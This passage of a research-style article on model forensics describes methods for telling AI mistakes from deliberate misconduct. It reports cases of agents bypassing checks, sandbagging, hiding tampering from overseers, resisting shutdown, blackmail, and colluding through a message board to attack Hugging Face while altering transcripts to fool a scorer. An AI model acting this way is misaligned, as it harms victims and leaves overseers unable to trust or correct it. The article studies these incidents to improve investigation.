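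Anthropic is careful about how far this finding extends. It confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and says complaints about Opus 3 were compatible with it. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The company is less careful when it says that "infrastructure bugs alone" caused users' problems. That claim is much harder to establish, particularly because Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

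These faults have no obvious place in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list, because nobody attacked Claude and it wasn't working as built. The faults come closest to the system factors in Ezell and colleagues' framework, which doesn't mention compilers or request routing but allows for new factors. An investigator at the clinic should add broken infrastructure to the list of possible causes.

#### The same trouble in 2026

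Anthropic's evaluations had been too noisy to reveal the faults, so it promised more sensitive ones and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. But in March 2026, it began investigating a new wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. It again found three overlapping causes, and its evaluations had again not reproduced the problems at first.

One cause was the instruction to keep replies short. Another was a decision to have the model reason less by default, which made the agent faster but less capable. The third was a bug in sessions idle for more than an hour. The software should have deleted the agent's old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it was doing things.

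Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as its customers.

The engineers later gave the faulty code to two Claude models to see whether an automated review could have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when it could also read the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

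## How can an investigator tell a mistake from a deliberate act?

Suppose the clinic's logs show that the assistant had both the doctor's letter and the nurse rule in its input when it sent the order. It may have misunderstood one of them, or understood both and sent the order anyway.

The right fix depends on whether the act was a mistake or deliberate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, perhaps deleting the code to make the system faster. In that case, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But a model trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

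The fix suggested earlier for the clinic, requiring a nurse's approval code, would stop an assistant that had misread the letter, but one determined to finish the renewal might copy a code from another patient's order. The clinic also needs to know whether to expect more serious problems. An assistant that knowingly breaks one rule may break others, whereas misreading a letter is weak evidence of how it handles other tasks.

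### Knowledge and motive

Researchers in model forensics call a harmful action a mistake if the AI system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated its user's intent. The clinic's unapproved order could be either, since the harm to the patient is the same in both cases.

Criminal courts make a similar distinction when they consider *mens rea*, the accused's state of mind. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that a court may ask whether someone acted purposely and knowingly, or was only reckless or negligent. People who deliberately avoid learning the facts can face a harsher penalty than people who had an innocent reason for not knowing them.

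Intent also depends on what a person believes. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, under which a court judges a person's intention on the facts as that person believed them to be. A man who sells flour believing it is cocaine can therefore be guilty of an attempt. By the same reasoning, an agent that attacks a real company believing the company is simulated doesn't intend to harm anyone, although it may have had good reason to doubt that belief.

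Some of the behaviour Anthropic found in its three incidents falls between a mistake and deliberate disobedience. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". It was also willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which Anthropic calls "recklessness". A report that classified this behaviour only as "mistake" or "misalignment" would lose this information, so an investigator should probably also record what evidence the model had seen and how it dealt with it.

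Courts can assume that a defendant has a state of mind, but it isn't clear what intent means for a language model. Model-forensics researchers mostly avoid the question by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. An investigator can test for a motive in this sense. For example, a preference for less work counts as a motive if it predicts what the model does on many tasks, even if nothing in the model resembles reluctance.

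### Testing for a motive

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper also titled *Model Forensics*, sets out a method for finding out why an AI agent did something worrying. The researchers built six simulated tasks, with files and tools, in which agents do such things, and practised working out why.

They began by reading the model's chain of thought for possible explanations. Because the chain of thought can mislead, they next worked out what each explanation predicted and changed the environment to see whether the prediction came true. This is a form of counterfactual replay in which the investigator chooses changes that separate one motive from another. At the clinic, the tests might look like this:

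| Possible explanation | What the investigator changes | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the letter | The letter names the drug and says plainly to stop it | Unapproved orders almost disappear |
| It thought the nurse rule didn't cover repeat prescriptions | The system prompt says that it does | Unapproved orders almost disappear |
| It was avoiding the wait for a nurse | The nurse answers sooner | Unapproved orders become rarer as the wait gets shorter |
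| It knew the order was forbidden and wanted to hide it | The assistant can choose which orders a nurse will review later | It steers the review away from its unapproved orders |

A change can easily affect more than the investigator intended. A plainer letter may also be longer and so harder to overlook, in which case a fall in unapproved orders wouldn't prove that the old wording had confused the assistant. A change can also do too little. If the nurse rule appears in two places and the investigator edits only one of them, the rule may seem to have no effect.

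Nobody can check the answer by looking up the model's true motive, so the researchers rely on independent experiments that reach the same conclusion. The experiments need different weaknesses, because five tests that look artificial to the model could all mislead in the same way.

In one of the paper's investigations, the AI model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test. It had read documentation describing how a high score would affect its deployment, so it seemed to be protecting its own interests. The researchers found that it had often taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform.

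In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Researchers who studied it concluded that frontier models do this strategically and weaker models don't. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that two models that cheat in the same way have the same motive.

### Why Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut

The paper's investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far the method can go. The researchers asked Kimi to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library. Type errors occur when a program uses the wrong sort of data, such as text in place of a number. The check would run whenever somebody tried to commit a change (save it to the project's history). Kimi also had to commit a small file of its own.

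The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check. It chose the workaround in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and attempts to justify itself, such as "My approach is more proper than the user's".

#### Was it deliberate?

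If Kimi was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less work to avoid. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly.

The researchers also considered whether Kimi had wrongly believed that it shouldn't fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them alone when the researchers presented the situation in the third person, but it never did.

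The falling rate alone would also fit a model that tries to fix the errors but gives up when there are too many. Kimi's remarks about effort make laziness a more likely explanation, and further experiments in the paper support it.

#### Did Kimi know the user would disapprove?

A model that knows it has done something wrong may try to hide it. Researchers tested this by letting Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A broad review would expose a shortcut that a narrow one would miss. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing every error.

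The researchers concluded that Kimi really was lazy, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They admit they could easily be wrong about the misalignment. Kimi might have recognised the test or found the choice of reviews confusing. It might also have known that the user would disapprove and still been unwilling to hide what it had done.

That last possibility is a serious problem for the test, because the definition of misalignment depends on what the model knew and doesn't require it to hide anything. People often break rules openly. Kimi's claim that its approach was more proper than the user's is also at least weak evidence that it knew the user wanted something else.

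How much the missing cover-up should count depends on how likely the test was to reveal one. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model knew it was defying the user. Suppose also that the test exposes a knowing model with probability d and never wrongly accuses an innocent one. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model knew is now

0.3(1 − d) / (0.3(1 − d) + 0.7)

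Nobody knows what d was for Kimi. The chance falls from 30% to about 4% if d was 0.9, but only to about 28% if d was 0.1, in which case the test was hardly worth running.

To estimate how reliably their tests distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act, researchers could try them on models whose motives they already know. They have tried a simple version in which an agent repays a friend whose account name is "jack.thompson". One agent also has a hidden task of sending money to a lookalike account, "jack.thompsom". Another agent repays the friend normally, and the researchers then edit its record so that every "thompson" reads "thompsom".

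Both records show a payment to the lookalike account, but only the first agent knew the account was the wrong one. A good method would incriminate the first agent and clear the second. The share of guilty agents it caught would estimate d.

### An unwanted warning and a lie

Aditya and Gerson, who worked on model forensics in the MATS research training programme, had earlier published more detailed accounts of two investigations. In both, the model's most obvious motive was only part of the explanation.

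#### The pitch to investors

Kimi K2.5 had to make a company's funding pitch as compelling as possible. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client used the product to surveil ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never added one.

The researchers then removed possible reasons for the warning. Removing the ethical problem, partly by having the product track vehicles instead of people, cut the rate from 65% to 35%. Stating that investors faced no risk cut it only to 54%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

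Some reasons had little visible effect until others were gone. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the share of runs with warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons, the same move cut it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have wrongly dismissed the country as irrelevant.

The warnings also depended on who would receive the email. Kimi warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. A model acting only on a moral objection to the surveillance would have warned them at more similar rates, so Kimi seems to have also been protecting people who were about to make a financial decision.

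When Kimi's reasoning mentioned its instructions, it usually treated them as a reason not to give the warning. The departure from them therefore seems to have been deliberate, which arguably makes the warning misalignment by the definition above. But many people would approve of the warning. A finding that a model acted deliberately is of limited use unless the investigator also reports the motive.

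#### The rigged test

In the other case, DeepSeek R1 took a simple maths test and then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had made the questions too easy to stop anyone from accurately assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs.

R1 might not have realised that the question covered the note. To check, the researchers changed the note so that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then reported it in 85 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the note was relevant.

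R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4% when a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering instead of an earlier copy, which suggests that an objection to weapons was not the main motive. R1 often argued in its chain of thought that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should therefore act consistently with it, which may explain the difference. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so it probably wasn't just more inclined to believe its own copy.

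The researchers then had R1 rewrite any sentence in its reasoning that mentioned the earlier copy's identity, as it reasoned, until the sentence no longer did. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This is good evidence that such sentences influenced R1, but changing who had tampered with the test produced a drop about three times as large. The same idea may have remained elsewhere in R1's reasoning, or something else about the earlier copy may have mattered.

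For a company that runs many copies of one model, a copy's loyalty to an earlier copy could be worse than a political objection to its developer's plans, because one copy's deception might spread to the others.

### Does a harmless explanation excuse the model?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers found what it calls benign explanations. Some of these explanations excuse the model much more than others.

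The shutdown test comes closest to fully clearing the models of deliberate misconduct. Models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when their instructions told them not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. A self-preservation motive would have given the models just as much reason to resist after the clarification.

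Misunderstanding may also explain why some Claude models refused to help UK AISI with certain safety research. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that it may have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

#### The blackmail test

The blackmail test, which studies models that blackmail people when faced with deletion, is harder to interpret. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed people.

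The instruction therefore accounts for most of the blackmail in that test, and a desire to survive may not be the main motive. But neither result shows that Opus 4.1 thought its user would approve. If a manager tells an employee to think hard about his future at the company and the employee then blackmails a colleague, the advice may have prompted him, but he still knew what he was doing.

Even without the instruction, Opus 4.1 used blackmail in nearly one run in five. The experiment identifies a trigger, which helps developers prevent the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model knew it was doing wrong. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests, so these rates shouldn't be applied to its newer models.

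#### A reminder that stopped the cheating

In a separate test, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general, and gave it a set of problems for checking its progress. Kimi often wrote the answers to those problems into the prompt, which raised the score without making GPT-3.5 any better at maths. Kimi stopped doing this when the software made it state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

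The researchers attributed the cheating to poor judgement, since Kimi stopped once it had to think about the problem. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to admit it in writing. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could give Kimi the same reminder without requiring an answer. If Kimi kept cheating after the reminder alone and stopped only when it had to answer, poor judgement would look less likely.

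"Benign" can also mean only that a model wasn't plotting against its user. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed tasks by methods the user wouldn't have endorsed, and attributed this to an overzealous drive to finish. That explanation would do little to reassure the clinic, because the same drive could lead to another unapproved order.

### Are human motives the right model?

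The language of motives may suit people better than AI systems. One part of a model might drive an action while another part represents it as wrong, and then there is no single answer to whether the model "knew" it was wrong. The underlying model may also shape its output in ways that the assistant character it plays is unaware of. Model-forensics researchers acknowledge both problems.

There is some evidence that models don't plan misbehaviour as a human saboteur would. In experiments in *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers varied how effective an unsanctioned action would be. Effectiveness should matter a great deal to a saboteur, but it had only a small effect on the models. The researchers suggest that models respond more to prominent features of the story they are in.

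They add that the models may not have understood the difference in effectiveness. Descriptions of this difference tended to be subtle, while threats and goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs.

The usual reply is that an explanation only has to predict behaviour. If "lazy" correctly predicts what Kimi will do when there are fewer errors to correct, a developer can use that explanation to choose a fix, whatever is happening inside the model. This is convincing when the purpose is to prevent a repeat, but less so when deciding whether the model was misaligned, because a factor can predict an action without establishing what the model knew when it acted.

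### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort tests of motive by making a model behave worse as well as better. Lindner and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models sometimes recognised the misdeed a test was designed to detect and then committed it on purpose. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated tests as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

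Aditya and Gerson distinguish evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, in which a model notices that its surroundings seem artificial but doesn't work out what the researchers are measuring, so it has no clear way to game the result. In the test with the funding pitch, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson concluded that the model had noticed the artificial setting without adjusting to it, and they left those runs out of their main analysis.

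This check catches only suspicions that the model writes down, and it may not apply to other models or tests. In May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom at Goodfire published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, whose title suggests the opposite result. *Propensity Inference* found that the most capable models it tested behaved slightly differently when the label for their reasoning was one common in alignment tests.

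Studying a real incident doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because every replay is artificial. The clinic's assistant was handling a real patient when it sent the order. If the pharmacy's simulated responses look wrong, the assistant may behave well in the replay for a reason that was absent on the night of the incident.

### Proving that a capable model acted deliberately

A misaligned model that was good at avoiding blame would misbehave when it had an innocent explanation. For example, it might skip the nurse's approval only when a letter was ambiguous. People would also be right to demand strong evidence, because many alarming cases have turned out to have ordinary causes.

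When a single transcript is ambiguous, an investigator can look for patterns across many. Suppose the clinic's assistant misreads letters equally often at all hours, but sends unapproved orders mainly when no nurse is monitoring the system. Confusion about the letters would not explain that pattern. The investigator would still need to rule out other differences between the shifts, such as slower responses from the pharmacy at night.

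Model-forensics researchers believe a less capable investigator can learn a lot about a more capable agent by observing it in many different situations. They don't expect this to work on a superintelligent system. They also argue that evidence of misalignment would be useful even if the developer kept the model in use, because the developer could restrict what the model does or give the safety team more staff and computing power.

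### If the chain of thought becomes less informative

Investigators depend on the chain of thought for ideas about what to test, although it is not a reliable account of a model's motives. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the funding pitch, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it gave a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem had the largest effect on its behaviour. When the researchers made Kimi rank its reasons, it most often put human rights first, so an investigator who asks a model for its motives should at least make it choose between them.

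In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning that prioritised protecting a particular subject, which made models more likely to choose that subject. Letting models think for longer didn't consistently have the same effect, and several models chose that subject less often. An experiment with inserted text can therefore show what a line of reasoning can do, but not how much it contributed to a decision the model made by itself.

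Investigators need more from an AI agent's chain of thought than some researchers think is needed for safety. Those researchers think it will be enough if a monitor can still use the chain of thought to answer specific questions, such as whether the agent is about to break a rule. But even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question correctly would help only an investigator who knew which questions to ask.

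Anthropic's testers, for example, planted false, defamatory material about the company in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model made up different results. An investigator would naturally ask whether it was lying to protect Anthropic. A closer look suggested that it had mistaken the planted text for an attack of the kind its training had taught it to ignore, which few people would have thought to ask about.

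Even if the clinic's provider releases only a brief summary of the assistant's reasoning, the investigator can still run every test in the table above. But the table contains only explanations somebody has already thought of. Examining the model's internal activity might suggest others, though the clinic would need the provider's help to do that.

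## What have investigations of real incidents found?

In July 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate what roughly 700 agents had done during the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days there over three visits, and their report is probably the most detailed public account of outsiders investigating an AI incident.

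*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on July 7 to 13, within the dates OpenAI set. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

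OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, and the attack developed from those messages.

### How the investigators handled the evidence

#### Messages and transcripts

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. The copy had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files agents had split up to share. After putting the fragments back together, the investigators had more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

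They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, all with the full chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

A message on the board often meant little by itself, so the investigators searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written it and for agents that had read it. The reasoning around each tool call showed what the writer wanted and whether the message changed what a reader did next. This also let the investigators trace instructions from agent to agent. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent.

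#### Checking for missing evidence

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A search like that can miss agents that did things the searcher didn't already suspect. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its writer. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those.

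OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. The investigators had been studying a minority of the activity, so OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set. This time it used a simpler rule, selecting any ExploitGym run from that week that was by one of the two models involved and mentioned the message board.

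The investigators repeated the check on the final collection, using another 100 messages. An AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. For six more, it found the probable writer but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended early or had a gap. It couldn't trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, and that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of activity on the board.

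The sample supports these figures fairly well. If the agents in the collection had written only 95% of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 out of 100 would have been

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.95⁹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

The true share is therefore probably above 95%, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish that it is much higher. The 95% confidence interval for the 93 exact matches is about 86% to 97%. The investigators separately estimated that gaps in the transcripts had removed 3–4% of the activity, which is consistent with these figures.

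A sample of messages can't reveal an agent that never posted any. The copy of the board also leaves out files that some agents exchanged through outside services, though the investigators' scans suggest that these exchanges were a small part of the communication.

#### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate them, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They then assumed that the steps between two such moments were equally long. If an agent saw the time t₁ and later t₂, with n steps from one to the other, the estimated time of step k is

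t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 and then, 60 steps later, 14:30. The formula puts step 20 at 14:10. If the first step was a 20-minute wait, step 20 would really have happened at about 14:23.

The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy.

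The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' figures were right to within seconds. For the other ten, the investigators had estimated the time, and they were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but checking ten estimates could easily miss an occasional bad one.

These errors can matter when deciding which agent did something first, though they hardly affect a chart of activity by the hour. At least three agents seem to have altered their transcripts before the agent whose technique caught on. Wijk and colleagues can't say why others didn't copy the earlier agents, but one possible explanation they give is that the estimated times are wrong.

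### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

The attack spread quickly once it began to work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in. Early on July 12, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, so they can't say what the agents would have done next.

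#### The scorer

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer (the program that marks the test) worked, in the hope of finding records of other ExploitGym runs there. The agents hardly needed to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

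The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The attack was therefore unnecessary even for cheating. An investigator who knew only how the test really worked would have struggled to explain the attack, because the explanation depends on what the agents believed.

The agents' motives also varied. One coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers were running the test's targets, which would have let the agents swap in easier ones. Others seem to have joined largely to help their "peers".

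The evidence for these motives comes from the agents' chains of thought and messages. OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun it with one thing changed, as the researchers who studied Kimi K2 Thinking did. They couldn't, for example, tell the agents how the scorer really worked and see whether the agents lost interest in Hugging Face. Their account of the motives fits what the agents wrote and did, but nobody has tested it by experiment.

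#### Did the agents know it was wrong?

The evidence about what the agents knew is stronger. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some raised ethical objections, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to approve an email to a real person because it considered it social engineering, and the agent that had asked for approval didn't send the email.

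The investigators also searched for agents that had considered warning a human. They found between three and six in about 1,300 transcripts, and none of those agents gave a warning.

Earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) gave a more favourable account of the agents, reporting that they may not have considered the work cheating. The public evidence then was mostly about the agents' actions, which look much worse alongside reasoning in which the agents admit that they are breaking the rules.

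### When agents alter the records

Agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that the record of an action didn't match what had happened. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and showed no sign of trying to mislead people.

The 7% is a minimum. The investigators' first search for deception missed all the alterations. A later search designed to find them identified 96 transcripts but missed others, including that of the agent that had started the message board.

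Wijk and colleagues doubt that there were better alterations that nobody noticed. The tests they saw were crude, and they would expect to see some intermediate attempts before an agent managed to alter its record without leaving a trace. This argument is reasonable, but it would be weaker for a more capable model that needed fewer attempts. The researchers also admit that a good enough alteration might be impossible to detect from the transcript.

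The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because agents could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator control of a system that ran Artifactory. The investigators had no transcripts from those days to check, but they consider tampering unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it.

Investigators can still use a transcript that an agent could have altered, but they need to compare it with records the agent couldn't reach. At the clinic, the best check on the assistant's account of an order would be the pharmacy's log. At OpenAI, the chain of thought was also useful because the agents made no apparent effort to disguise it. An agent would often alter an output and then note in its reasoning that the change had worked. Investigators can't count on this in future, particularly if models learn that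 people read their reasoning.

### AI agents as analysts

The investigators had far too much material to read. If the average transcript was 2 million tokens long, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one. Reading 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. They rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The human investigators read selected passages and checked what they could. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

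Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Its security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's safety guardrails prevented the analysis. According to Fortune, the team then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The METR and Redwood investigators had the same trouble with OpenAI's filters until the company gave them unfiltered access. Records of a cyberattack contain working attack code, so a filter may not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Investigators should probably arrange access to a suitable model before an incident, since a victim may need one within hours.

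#### Their mistakes

Some of the analysis agents' errors were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that sorted messages by purpose was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records that the investigators merged the two categories.

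Their reports also often failed to highlight the most important findings, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had.

#### Taking the agent's side

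A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case. It suggested that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. A human investigator would be unlikely to accept approval from accomplices as an excuse.

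This kind of bias is harder to correct than a missing number. It affects both which passages human investigators see and how the analysis describes them. Wijk and colleagues worry that their report may make the agents' reasoning look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive.

#### Could the analyst have lied?

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it lied or deliberately misled them, especially since it was reading transcripts full of agents colluding. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have noticed them.

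This matters most for findings that something didn't happen. If an analysis agent reports an altered transcript, a person can check by opening the transcript, but nobody can confirm a report that agents rarely tried to deceive humans without repeating the search.

An investigator could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer and comparing the results. Hugging Face's analysis had this advantage, perhaps by accident, because GLM 5.2 had no part in the attack. The investigator could also plant some transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the analyst reports. Either check could fail, because two models may miss the same things, and a model that recognised the planted cases might report only those.

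### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* quotes Hugging Face describing the attacker as "an autonomous agent framework". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains how the two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to an outside account where its agents had been storing files. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These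 matches are strong evidence because each company made its findings before the two shared them.

The three published accounts agree on the main events but differ on several points:

| | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Logs of the attacker's actions | Messages and transcripts, with reasoning | Records from its own research systems |
| Period | July 9–13 | Mostly July 7–13 | May to late July |
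| Attacker | An autonomous agent system | About 700 agents | Agents running two models |
| What the attacker wanted | The test's solutions | Information about the scorer | Models, datasets and solutions related to the test |
| Working credentials found on July 10 | Not given | 2 | 14 |

#### The number of attackers

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. Its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to "the agent", in the singular, throughout its summary. To the victim, hundreds of agents sharing tools and stolen credentials would be hard to distinguish from one busy attacker. Only OpenAI had the transcripts that could tell them apart.

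The two reconstructions support each other on timing. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 actions on July 11, 44% of the total. That was also the busiest day in Wijk and colleagues' data. The agreement is useful because a different company recorded those actions, although the agents had also taken control of some of that company's machines.

#### The motive

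Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by getting the test's solutions. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, among other material. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more than the solutions. They have the best evidence, because they read the agents' reasoning and saw that the agents already had the flags.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since all of them describe cheating and different agents had different goals. But the fix would depend on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the solutions, the test's makers could protect the solutions better. If they were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, OpenAI could tell agents how it scores them. In either case, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks.

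#### The credentials

The difference between 2 and 14 credentials is harder to explain. Both accounts describe an agent that found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the board. Perhaps Wijk and colleagues counted only the ones that the agent tried first. They couldn't compare the figures because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published their own. OpenAI was better placed to notice a difference, because it had read and commented on drafts of their report. The number hardly changes the account of what happened, but a lawyer trying to discredit either report would probably start with this discrepancy.

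#### The origin of the behaviour

OpenAI's account starts two months before the attack. On May 8, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without files from the internet. It spent a long time looking for a way round the problem and accidentally left a file on Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and began to write their own.

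OpenAI says that it trained the agents behind the July message board while this earlier board existed. That suggests a cause, because agents that got what they needed from the earlier board may have scored better, and training would then have made them more likely to look for one. But OpenAI reports no experiment showing that this caused the behaviour. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the earlier board, so nobody independent has checked this part of OpenAI's account.

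The longer history also changes who looks responsible. An account starting on July 8 would show agents inventing a message board during a badly designed test, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several chances to act. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

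### When testers investigate their own tests

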